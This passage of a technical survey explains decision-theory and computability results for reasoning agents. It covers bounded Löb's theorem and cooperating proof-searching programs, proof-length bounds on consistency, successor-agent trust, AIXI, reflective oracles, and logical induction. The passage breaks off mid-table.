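1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L(k) for which T proves, for all k, that L(k) is equivalent to □[g(k)] L(k) → p(k). In words, L(k) is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". One proof covers every k, so its length is fixed.
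2. To apply this to a particular k, we substitute the number k. This adds a multiple of log k symbols.
3. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Joining it to the result of line 2 gives a proof of □[g(k)] L(k) → p(k), which has g(k) symbols plus a multiple of log k.
4. On the same supposition, T can prove □[g(k)] L(k). By the last assumption about T, this takes at most a multiple of g(k) symbols.
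5. Joining the proofs from lines 3 and 4 gives a proof of p(k). Its total length is at most a multiple of g(k), which is less than f(k) when k is large.
6. So for all large k, □[g(k)] L(k) implies □[f(k)] p(k), which implies p(k) by the first hypothesis. But this makes L(k) true. T can carry out the whole argument for all large k at once, so it proves L(k) for all of them in a single proof of fixed length.
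7. Substituting a particular k again adds a multiple of log k symbols. For large k, L(k) therefore has a proof of fewer than g(k) symbols, and T can prove this too. By line 6, T proves p(k) for all large k.

The argument avoids an endless series of proofs about proofs because L(k) refers to itself and T only has to confirm one short proof. Its proofs have length around log k or (log k)², which is well below k.

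Critch also showed that FairBot(k) cooperates with a broad class of programs beyond its own copies, roughly those that cooperate with anyone whose cooperation is easy to verify. In a version by Critch and colleagues, the programs can randomise, and each cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 when q is 0.99.

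### Self-fulfilling defection

The bounded theorem also implies that some agents defect. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. When k is large, two copies defect against each other, because a short proof that they defect would make them defect. This happens even though CupodBot looks more generous than FairBot(k).

Another program defects if it finds a short proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues thought this program would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the program defects against every opponent when k, the limit on proof length, is large. A short proof that the program defects would make "I cooperate" false, so it would also give a short proof of the conditional,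 which would make the program defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that a short proof that the program defects exists.

This is a spurious proof like those in the previous section, but the program that finds it has no oracle. As Critch wrote in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness".

### How large does k have to be?

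Critch's theorem shows that a large enough k exists but doesn't calculate it. Critch and colleagues note that 10 characters are too few even to prove that a program that always defects will defect, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough. They leave open how long the proofs must be for games like the one between two FairBots.

Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They work in one specific theory, a slight extension of Peano arithmetic, and prove a bound on the work needed to confirm a proof, rather than assuming one. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, not a fixed multiple of it. It still suffices for large k, because the argument only has to confirm proofs that are very short compared with k.

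A bound this large is of little use for estimating practical limits, though. Ignoring constants, k stays above the 16th power of its base-2 logarithm only once k exceeds about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold may be far smaller, since the polynomial is only an upper bound.

The time needed to find the proof is a separate problem. Trying every string would take far too long even for modest k. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If each program tries the right proof first, both will cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots with a well-guided search could cooperate on a home computer. Duclaux and colleagues don't test this conjecture, because they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

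### Simulation instead of proof

Programs can also cooperate by running each other's code. If each program always ran the other, neither would finish, because every run would start another one. Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in 2019 that uses randomness. In its simplest form, the program cooperates with a small probability ε without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs its opponent to see how it would play against this program, and copies that move. If ε is 0.05, a chain of simulations between two copies has 20 links on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the others do too. An opponent that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time.

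This method halts with probability 1 and needs neither proofs nor an oracle. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) praise it as simple and robust, but note that it is hard to extend to more than two players and can't support every outcome that program-reading players could sustain. They show that a modified version can support all of these outcomes if the programs share a source of random numbers. Without a shared source, simulating programs can't support all of them, even if the programs take a more general form.

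Critch and colleagues argue that a proof search can be more efficient than simulation if it begins with self-fulfilling hypotheses like "we both cooperate", because one short proof then replaces the whole chain of simulations. Trying every possible proof, however, seems to take much more computation than simulation.

### Outcomes that depend on a failed search

Two FairBots cooperate because a proof exists. Some other outcomes depend on a proof not existing, and these are harder to establish within the limit on proof length. A program can detect that its own proof search has failed by running it to the end, but an opponent needs a short proof that the search will fail in order to predict this.

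Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of what a program does after a failed search for proofs of at most k symbols can't always fit within k symbols itself. Consider a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, so the theory would have proved something false. The search therefore fails and the program defects. Any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols, because the program would have found a shorter one and cooperated.

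Barász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot and with itself but not with a program that always cooperates. Before cooperating, PrudentBot must prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot defects against that program only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that the search fails without assuming its own consistency. The original PrudentBot therefore adds that assumption as an axiom for the second proof.

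Duclaux and colleagues give PrudentBot and FairBot the same theory and the same limit k. For large k, the two programs either both cooperate or both defect, but nobody knows which. To cooperate, PrudentBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot(k) defects against a constant defector. If such a proof exists, the theory can also prove, in about k symbols, that none of its proofs of about k symbols reaches a contradiction. They study 78 pairings of twelve programs, and the outcomes of 9 depend on this kind of question.

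They settle the game between FairBot(k) and CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open, by a different method. In their theory, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns one program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot(k) never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates. This result holds for every k, not just large ones.

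### What a theory can prove about its own short proofs

Let T be a consistent theory of the usual kind, and let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". T proves Con(n) for each particular n, since there are only finitely many strings to check. A proof that checked them all would grow exponentially in length with n.

Much shorter proofs exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether the length could be polynomial in n, and that Pudlák later showed it can for many theories, including Peano arithmetic and the standard axioms of set theory. T can't define truth for all of its own sentences, but a proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those. T can then rule out a contradiction in all such proofs, without listing them, by proving that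 the relevant axioms are true, that the rules of inference preserve truth and that a contradiction is not true.

Friedman also proved a lower bound on the length of these proofs. For some ε > 0 that depends on T, every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols. The argument uses a sentence D(n) equivalent to "D(n) has no proof of at most n symbols". If D(n) had such a proof, it would be false, so in a sound theory D(n) is true and all its proofs are longer than n symbols. T has a short derivation of D(n) from Con(m), where m is some fixed power of n. This is because if D(n) had a proof of at most n symbols, T could prove that this proof exists, which contradicts D(n), and the whole derivation of the contradiction would take at most m symbols. So Con(m) can't have a proof much shorter than n symbols.

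Pudlák gives tighter bounds for theories with finitely many axioms, in a proof system that lets one name an object and reuse the name. The shortest proof of Con(n) has at most a constant multiple of n symbols and at least a constant multiple of n/(log n)².

Friedman's bound gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as Pudlák and *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) both point out. If T proved "for every n, Con(n)", we could prove each case by substituting n, which adds only about log n symbols. For large n, the resulting proof would be shorter than the n^ε symbols that Friedman's bound requires.

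### Trusting a successor with limited proofs

These results give an agent a limited way round the Löbian obstacle. Suppose, as before, that agent A wants to build B, which has the same theory T and acts only on proofs that its actions keep the archive intact. B can't check a proof of more than n symbols if it will run for at most n steps, or if its code limits proofs to that length. Let S_b be the sentence "if B does b, then the archive stays intact". A then only needs T to prove □[n] S_b → S_b for each action b.

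T can prove this in polynomial length using the same limited definition of truth, so B's axioms can be as strong as A's. Bounded Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when T proves the implication for all large n at once.

However, A may need longer proofs than it allows B to use. Suppose it takes 10n symbols to prove in T that T's proofs of n symbols can be trusted. An agent with a limit of 10^12 symbols can then approve a successor with a limit of 10^11, which can approve one with a limit of 10^10, and the twelfth successor can use only one symbol. If it took n^2 symbols instead, the limits would fall from 10^12 to 10^6, 1,000, 31 and 5. The agents all keep the same axioms, but their proof limits shrink until they run out, just as the series from T7 to T0 ran out of theories.

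An agent A could avoid most of this proof length by using stronger axioms than its successor B. If A's theory proves that B's theory is consistent, A needs only about log n symbols to prove that B's theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. But each successor then has to use a weaker theory, as in the series from T7 to T0.

The opposite case, in which the successor has the stronger axioms, probably requires much longer proofs. Let T+ be T with the added axiom "T is consistent". Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T+ is free of contradictions of up to n symbols. Proving this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) notes that if such conjectures are right, a proof in the weaker theory can rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself. Some smaller additions still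 allow short proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of this kind for Peano arithmetic plus a weaker consistency statement.

None of this lets A trust a successor that may use proofs of any length. Pudlák's later paper *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a program that, given n, writes a proof of Con(n) in polynomial time. Even a weak theory can prove that the program succeeds for every n, so T proves "for every n, T proves Con(n)". To get from there to "for every n, Con(n)", T would have to prove that whatever it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

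## What does an agent need to predict other agents as powerful as itself?

The programs in the previous section follow simple fixed rules, so a short proof can show what they do. An agent that learns from experience and looks for the best action is harder to predict, especially for another agent of the same kind. AIXI, the best-known ideal learner, can't consider an environment that contains a second AIXI. An oracle that answers some questions at random removes this limit, but only for agents that share the oracle. A halting oracle isn't enough, because it doesn't answer questions about machines that call it.

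### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible in an environment it doesn't know. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Later rewards usually count for less.

AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a program can simulate, with higher probabilities for shorter programs. For example, a program for "the lever always gives a reward of 1" is shorter than one for "the lever gives a reward of 1 except at step 7,301", so the simpler rule starts out more probable. After each percept, AIXI raises the probability of the environments that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan across all the environments and takes the first action of the best plan.

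Some programs on the list eventually stop producing percepts. Because of the halting problem, no program can filter out all of these in advance, so AIXI keeps them and treats them as environments that might end.

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and says its major drawback is that it is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that it is uncomputable using an environment designed to deny it reward. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then we could write an environment μ that runs this program alongside the agent. μ gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. Once the agent does anything else, μ gives a reward of 1 at every later step.

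Since μ is computable, it is on AIXI's list with some starting probability, say one in a million. When AIXI acts in μ, it always earns 0. By a standard result about this kind of learning, AIXI's expectations about its own course of action converge to the truth, so it eventually expects less than a millionth of the maximum reward. But μ has predicted every percept correctly, so its probability is still at least one in a million, and in μ any other action would earn the maximum from then on. The other action therefore has an expected value of at least a millionth of the maximum, so AIXI should take it. This is a contradiction, because the other action is by definition one that AIXI doesn't take.

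AIXI's list also can't include a never-ending environment that shows it a second AIXI's moves. A program that simulated that environment would compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter think a model of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it and it can't guide practical research. Two features of AIXI make limit-computability difficult to achieve.

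One difficulty is that AIXI has to break ties. To choose between two actions, it compares their expected rewards, and approximations can't always settle whether one is greater. An agent that accepts any action within some margin ε of the best one doesn't need to detect ties.

The other is that AIXI's original definition counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action pays 1 and then ends the environment, while another pays 0.01 and is followed by an endless series of zeros. By the original definition, AIXI takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter also study a version that counts every reward, which takes the 1 and is easier to compute. For agents with an infinite future and discounted rewards, they show that the following oracles are strong enough:

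| Agent | For the best action | For an action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true environment, which never ends | Halting oracle | No oracle |
| AIXI, counting every reward | Level-2 oracle | Halting oracle |
| AIXI, original definition | Level-3 oracle | Level-2 oracle |

An agent that only has to plan in a known, computable environment can approximate the best action as closely as needed with ordinary computation. AIXI needs more than ordinary computation because it has to learn which environment it is in, and the candidates include programs that may stop.

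An agent that only has to choose nearly optimal actions can still need an oracle. Leike and Hutter construct starting probabilities under which even a nearly optimal AIXI with a fixed lifetime would solve the halting problem. They give weight 1/2 to an environment that shows the agent the number of a program and offers two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1/2. Action β gives a reward of 1 if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends with no reward. All other environments have a total weight of 1/8, which is allowed because the weights may add up to less than 1.

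If the program halts, β is worth at least 1/2, and α at most 1/4 + 1/8. If it doesn't halt, α is worth at least 1/4, and β at most 1/8. The better action is worth at least 1/8 more in both cases, so any agent that always comes within 1/9 of the optimum picks β exactly when the program halts.

### AIXItl

AIXItl is a version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the expected reward, averaged over AIXI's list of environments. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs it proves never overestimate. To choose each action, it runs all the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

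AIXItl is optimal in the sense that none of these candidates ever gives a higher estimate of its expected reward than the one AIXItl acts on. Since the estimates are provably not too high, a high estimate guarantees a high expected reward. But the claim doesn't cover a program that would earn more and has no short proof that its estimates aren't too high, or one that underestimates its own reward.

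AIXItl also compares itself only with programs much faster than it is. It takes about t × 2^l steps per action, because it may have to run every program of up to l bits. A candidate limited to t steps therefore can't predict a second AIXItl by running it, so AIXItl has much the same difficulty predicting its equals as AIXI does.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had already met this difficulty. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by doing so. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who repeat a known game end up playing approximately such an equilibrium if each responds optimally to their beliefs and gives some positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this positive probability a grain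 of truth.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes a best response to any belief about which of its strategies the other players use. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small such set for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best response. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

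The set of all computable strategies is much larger, but it fails for the same reason as AIXI. If a player assigns every strategy in the set a nonzero probability, its optimal response is usually uncomputable and therefore outside the set.

### An oracle that may answer at random

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and each knows the other's code. They can't both predict each other correctly. If the first player chose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails, but the first would predict that and choose tails too, contradicting its choice of heads. Starting from tails leads to a similar contradiction. If the players try to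 predict by running each other's code, neither run ever finishes.

Since a halting oracle doesn't cover players that call it, Fallenstein and colleagues propose a reflective oracle instead. Let M be a program that may flip coins and call the oracle O, and that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. A question to the oracle is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. O is reflective if, for every such pair:

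- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, then O answers 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, then O answers 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, O may answer 1 with any probability. M's output probabilities are those it has when it can call O, and O draws each answer independently, even when a program repeats a query.

A program M can query the oracle O about whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of O's answer. Suppose O answers 1 with probability x, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is less than 1/2, then 1 − x is greater than 1/2, so O has to answer 1 with certainty, which contradicts x being less than 1/2. If x is greater than 1/2, O has to answer 0 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. But if x is 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and O is allowed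 to answer 1 with probability 1/2.

The oracle has then predicted M's probability correctly, but not what M will do on a particular run. Suppose one of the gates discussed earlier queries the oracle on (q, 1/2), where q is a contrary candidate that makes the same query and does the opposite of the answer. The gate accepts q half the time, and q succeeds half the time. The reflective oracle removes the contradiction, but the gate's verdict on q is still unreliable.

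### How agents use the oracle

Each agent of Fallenstein and colleagues chooses between actions 0 and 1 by asking a single question. A program E runs the agent's world once with each action, which gives two utilities between 0 and 1. It then outputs 1 with probability

(1 + utility of action 1 − utility of action 0) / 2.

On average, this is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle about the pair (E, 1/2) and takes the action it returns. Other agents of the same kind can exist in the world without causing an endless chain of simulations, because running each one takes only one call to the oracle.

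In matching pennies, let heads be action 1 and a win be worth 1. Suppose the first player chooses heads with probability x and the second with probability y. The first player wins with probability y if it chooses heads and 1 − y if it chooses tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability (1 + y − (1 − y))/2 = y. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were greater than 1/2, the first player would have to choose heads, so the second would have to choose tails, and y would be 0. If y were less than 1/2, the first would have to choose tails, so the second would have to choose heads, and y would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so y is 1/2, and a similar argument shows that x is 1/2.

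This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. In general, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective for the questions they ask. They also show that each equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. For example, two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. They both keep left with one reflective oracle and right with another.

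These agents compare what each action would cause, holding the other players' actions fixed. They therefore defect against each other in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they are exact copies, whereas two copies of FairBot cooperate.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof looks for two infinite tables that agree with each other. The answer table gives, for each question (M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. The output table gives, for each program at each stage of its run, the probability that it will output 1. We can use any such pair of tables to write a new pair:

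- The new answer for (M, p) is 1 if the output table gives M a probability above p, and 0 if it gives M a probability below p. If the probability is exactly p, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- The new output probability for M depends on M's next step. If M halts, it is M's output. If M makes an ordinary step, it is the old probability for the stage that follows. If M flips a coin or calls the oracle, it is the average of the old probabilities for the stages that may follow, weighted by how likely each one is.

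If these rules allow a pair of tables to be its own replacement, the pair's answer table describes a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such a pair exists.

The theorem requires the set of permitted replacements to have no gaps, which random answers make possible. For the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer, the rules replace x with 1 if x is below 1/2 and with 0 if x is above 1/2. If the oracle could answer only 0 or 1, no value of x would be its own replacement. With random answers, x can be 1/2, where the rules allow any replacement, including 1/2 itself.

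The proof doesn't give a method for finding the tables. For a finite set of n questions, a program can find the answers by solving a game if the programs in these questions query the oracle only about each other, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers. For three questions and at most two queries per program, this game has 15 players. Agents in a small, known game therefore don't need an oracle that answers every possible question.

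### Agents that can learn about their equals

A learning agent also has to consider programs that may never halt. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition so that O must answer 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. O must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, and it can give either answer in between. In effect, O divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. An agent can therefore treat every program on its list as an environment that never ends.

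Leike and colleagues use this to define the set of all environments that a randomised program can compute by calling one fixed reflective oracle. Like AIXI, a Bayesian agent for this set gives each environment a probability, updates it and looks for the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and colleagues show that the agent can do all this by calling the same oracle. To choose between two actions, it asks the oracle which is better and follows the answer. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, but either action will do, so the agent doesn't need to detect ties.

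The agent is therefore a program that calls the oracle, so an environment that contains other agents like it belongs to the set. Each agent assigns the others a positive probability, which solves the grain of truth problem. The set also contains every computable environment, so the agents can learn about ordinary programs as well as each other.

Agents that give the truth a positive probability (a "grain of truth") may still not learn to play well if they don't know the rules of the game. Suppose two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game, or that there is another player. One keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time and the second wins one third. Each could do better, but each may have started with a strong belief that any departure from its pattern would lead to zero reward forever. Neither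 agent departs from its pattern, so neither finds out that this belief is wrong.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making agents explore. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best plan for that environment for some time before picking again. The second player above would eventually pick an environment in which tails is harmless and try it. Leike and colleagues show that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over the set, the probability that any given agent is within ε of its best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, including games that are never repeated. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs.

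This guarantee compares the agent's strategy with the best one available from its current position, so a strategy can count as optimal even if exploration has already caused a permanent loss. The agents also may not learn how others would respond in situations that never arise.

### A proof for known games, and its limits

Leike and colleagues (2016) also said that Kalai and Lehrer's result follows immediately for players who know the game and know that the other players are Bayesian. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find that the 2016 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, didn't fully prove this. They supply a proof, show that the players don't need to know how the others reason, and extend the oracle to agents with more than two actions.

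In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. Programs with access to the oracle may be unable to compute such a response.

This also explains how the result avoids an impossibility theorem by John Nachbar. One of Nachbar's assumptions is, roughly, that for every random strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that uses only actions the random strategy is reasonably likely to take. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that violates this assumption. At step t, it uses the oracle to find out what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each one takes at least one action that this strategy would never take.

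Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another difficulty in 2001. If we add a small random real number to each payoff, two actions will almost never have exactly the same expected value. Rational players would then stop choosing at random, and one of them could exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs, and that the oracle can create exact ties by choosing how to count non-halting programs. The reply is sound, but it means the theorem doesn't show that equilibrium play would survive every small change in the payoffs.

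The oracle can also help an agent predict itself. An existing design called Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions from experience instead of planning them, and picks the current action that looks best given those predictions. For the predictions to be consistent, the agent's own strategy must be among those it considers. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle makes this possible.

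All the multi-agent results assume that the agents use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. In the two-driver example, a driver whose oracle predicts that everyone keeps left would collide with one whose oracle predicts that everyone keeps right. The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent that uses the oracle to model both itself and its environment.

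### Is a reflective oracle stronger than a halting oracle?

Querying a reflective oracle about a machine that runs a program e may not reveal whether e halts. Suppose the machine M runs e and outputs 1 if e stops. The oracle must answer 1 to the query (M, 1/2) if e halts, but it may also answer 1 if e never halts, because M then has no output.

This freedom allows a reflective oracle to encode the solution to the halting problem in its answers about programs that never output anything. Wyeth and colleagues note that, for this kind of reason, some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. But reflectiveness doesn't require any of this extra information, so the results about agents don't depend on it.

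Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm uses a list of all possible questions and builds up the answers in stages. At stage k, it chooses answer probabilities for the first k questions, as multiples of 2^−k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps each and checks that nothing they have done so far contradicts the chosen answers. If it can't consistently extend its choices to the next stage, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Each stage has finitely many options, and a reflective oracle exists, so the choices at each stage eventually stop changing.

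This oracle is strictly weaker than a halting oracle. A program with a halting oracle can calculate the reflective oracle's final answer probabilities to any desired precision, but a program with the reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. Suppose one could. It could then estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether this same program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. Suppose it outputs 0 if this estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Its output is then certain, so the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 distinguishes these cases, so the program always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction.

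A program that only asks the oracle receives a random answer and can't learn x exactly from any number of answers. This keeps the oracle consistent, but the randomness doesn't help an agent decide more questions. Ordinary programs can flip coins too, and a similar argument shows that they still can't compute a reflective oracle. The agent's extra power comes from guaranteed correct answers about programs that call the same oracle.

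### What a computable approximation loses

With the limit-computable oracle, the strategies that reach equilibrium are limit-computable too. An ordinary program can therefore approximate each decision by running more and more stages of the construction. Leike and colleagues think this suggests that their result might lead to practical methods.

However, as with other limit-computable problems, the program generally can't determine when its answers are final. At stage 10, it has covered only ten questions and run each program for at most ten steps. The search also takes a lot of computation, because ten probabilities that are each a multiple of 1/1,024 already have about 10^30 possible combinations.

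The equilibrium guarantees apply to the final answers. If an agent must act by a deadline, its current approximation may predict the other agents wrongly, and limit-computability sets no bound on how long the error will last. Two agents that stop at different stages may also use different answers, in which case they no longer share an oracle.

If every agent instead stops at the same fixed stage, the agents' strategies become ordinary computable programs. An opponent with enough extra computing time can then calculate the agents' exact probabilities and exploit any that are wrong, but the agents can't in general do the same to the opponent.

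## Can a computable agent with uncertain beliefs replace the oracle?

An agent without an oracle often has to act before it can find out whether a program halts or a sentence has a proof. A proof search with a length limit gives it little guidance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that such a search either finds the proof within its limit or doesn't. Probabilities would let the agent make finer distinctions. For example, it might launch a successor only if it puts the chance that the successor ever deletes the archive below one in a million.

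A computable procedure called logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. In the limit, these probabilities contain as much information as a halting oracle. But the agent can't tell how close its current probabilities are to their final values, and probabilities alone don't determine which action it should take.

### Why probability theory assumes logical omniscience

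*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of being uncertain about what a computer will output. We might know its program but not its input, which could depend on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we might know both but not have had time to work out the result, for instance if the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Probability theory tells us how to learn about the coin by observing it, but we can only learn about the digit of π by thinking for longer.

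The rules of probability do not allow this second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of B.

The Dutch book argument, a traditional defence of these rules, shows that people who break them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can offer a sure loss to anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient bettor would be safe from every such bookmaker.

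Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study probabilities that respect everything Peano arithmetic proves. Every theorem has probability 1, and if two sentences provably can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. No ordinary program can follow these rules perfectly, but a program with a halting oracle can. It goes through all sentences in order and adds each one to the axioms unless the axioms and the sentences already added refute it. It gives probability 1 to the sentences it adds and 0 to the rest. A weighted average of several such assignments gives less extreme probabilities.

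Suppose an ordinary program could calculate probabilities like these. We could then go through the sentences in order and, for each sentence S, add either S or its negation to a list, choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything already on the list. The list would be a consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that settles every sentence, and a program could decide which sentences are on it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such an extension, so no ordinary program can calculate these probabilities.

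We might also want the probability of "every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n such numbers are all sums of two primes. Mercier and colleagues show that if we require this for every statement about all numbers, the probabilities must be 1 for every truth of arithmetic and 0 for every falsehood. No oracle at any finite level can calculate these probabilities.

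Without this condition, the probabilities can be limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues consider even limit-computable probabilities useless to finite reasoners, because we never know how far the current value is from the final one, or whether it is too high or too low. Logical induction still has this difficulty, but it adds a requirement on the intermediate probabilities.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

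Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Their model has three parts:

- A deductive process lists the theorems known on each day. For example, its list for day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n symbols.
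- A market is a program that gives every sentence a price on each day.
- A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. It has to write its strategy for day n in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of truth values to sentences that is consistent with that day's theorems in propositional logic. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, its losses are bounded but its gains are not. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

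For instance, suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. Until the proof appears, the trader might in principle lose everything it has spent. After that, its gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose shares in two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and there is a proof that at least one of the sentences is true. One share of each would together cost 50 cents and be worth at least a dollar, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence is true.

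Continuity matters because some sentences are about the market itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling when the price of this sentence reached 50 cents, there might be no price at which they would stop trading. If a trader's orders instead change gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

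### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm includes more traders each day. It limits how much each can lose and combines them into a single trader that would exploit the market if any of them could. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices.

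A simplified market with two traders shows how trading corrects prices. Each day there is a new sentence stating that a certain program outputs 0 when given that day's number. All the sentences are true, and a proof of each appears overnight. Trader A values every sentence at 90 cents, and trader B at 30 cents. Each starts with $1 and trades a number of shares equal to its money times the gap between the price and its valuation, with both amounts in dollars.

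On day 1, the traders' orders balance at 60 cents a share, and A buys 0.3 shares from B for 18 cents. The proof makes those shares worth 30 cents, so A gains 12 cents and B loses 12. A then has more money to trade with, which raises the next price.

| Day | Price | A's money | B's money | Shares A buys from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
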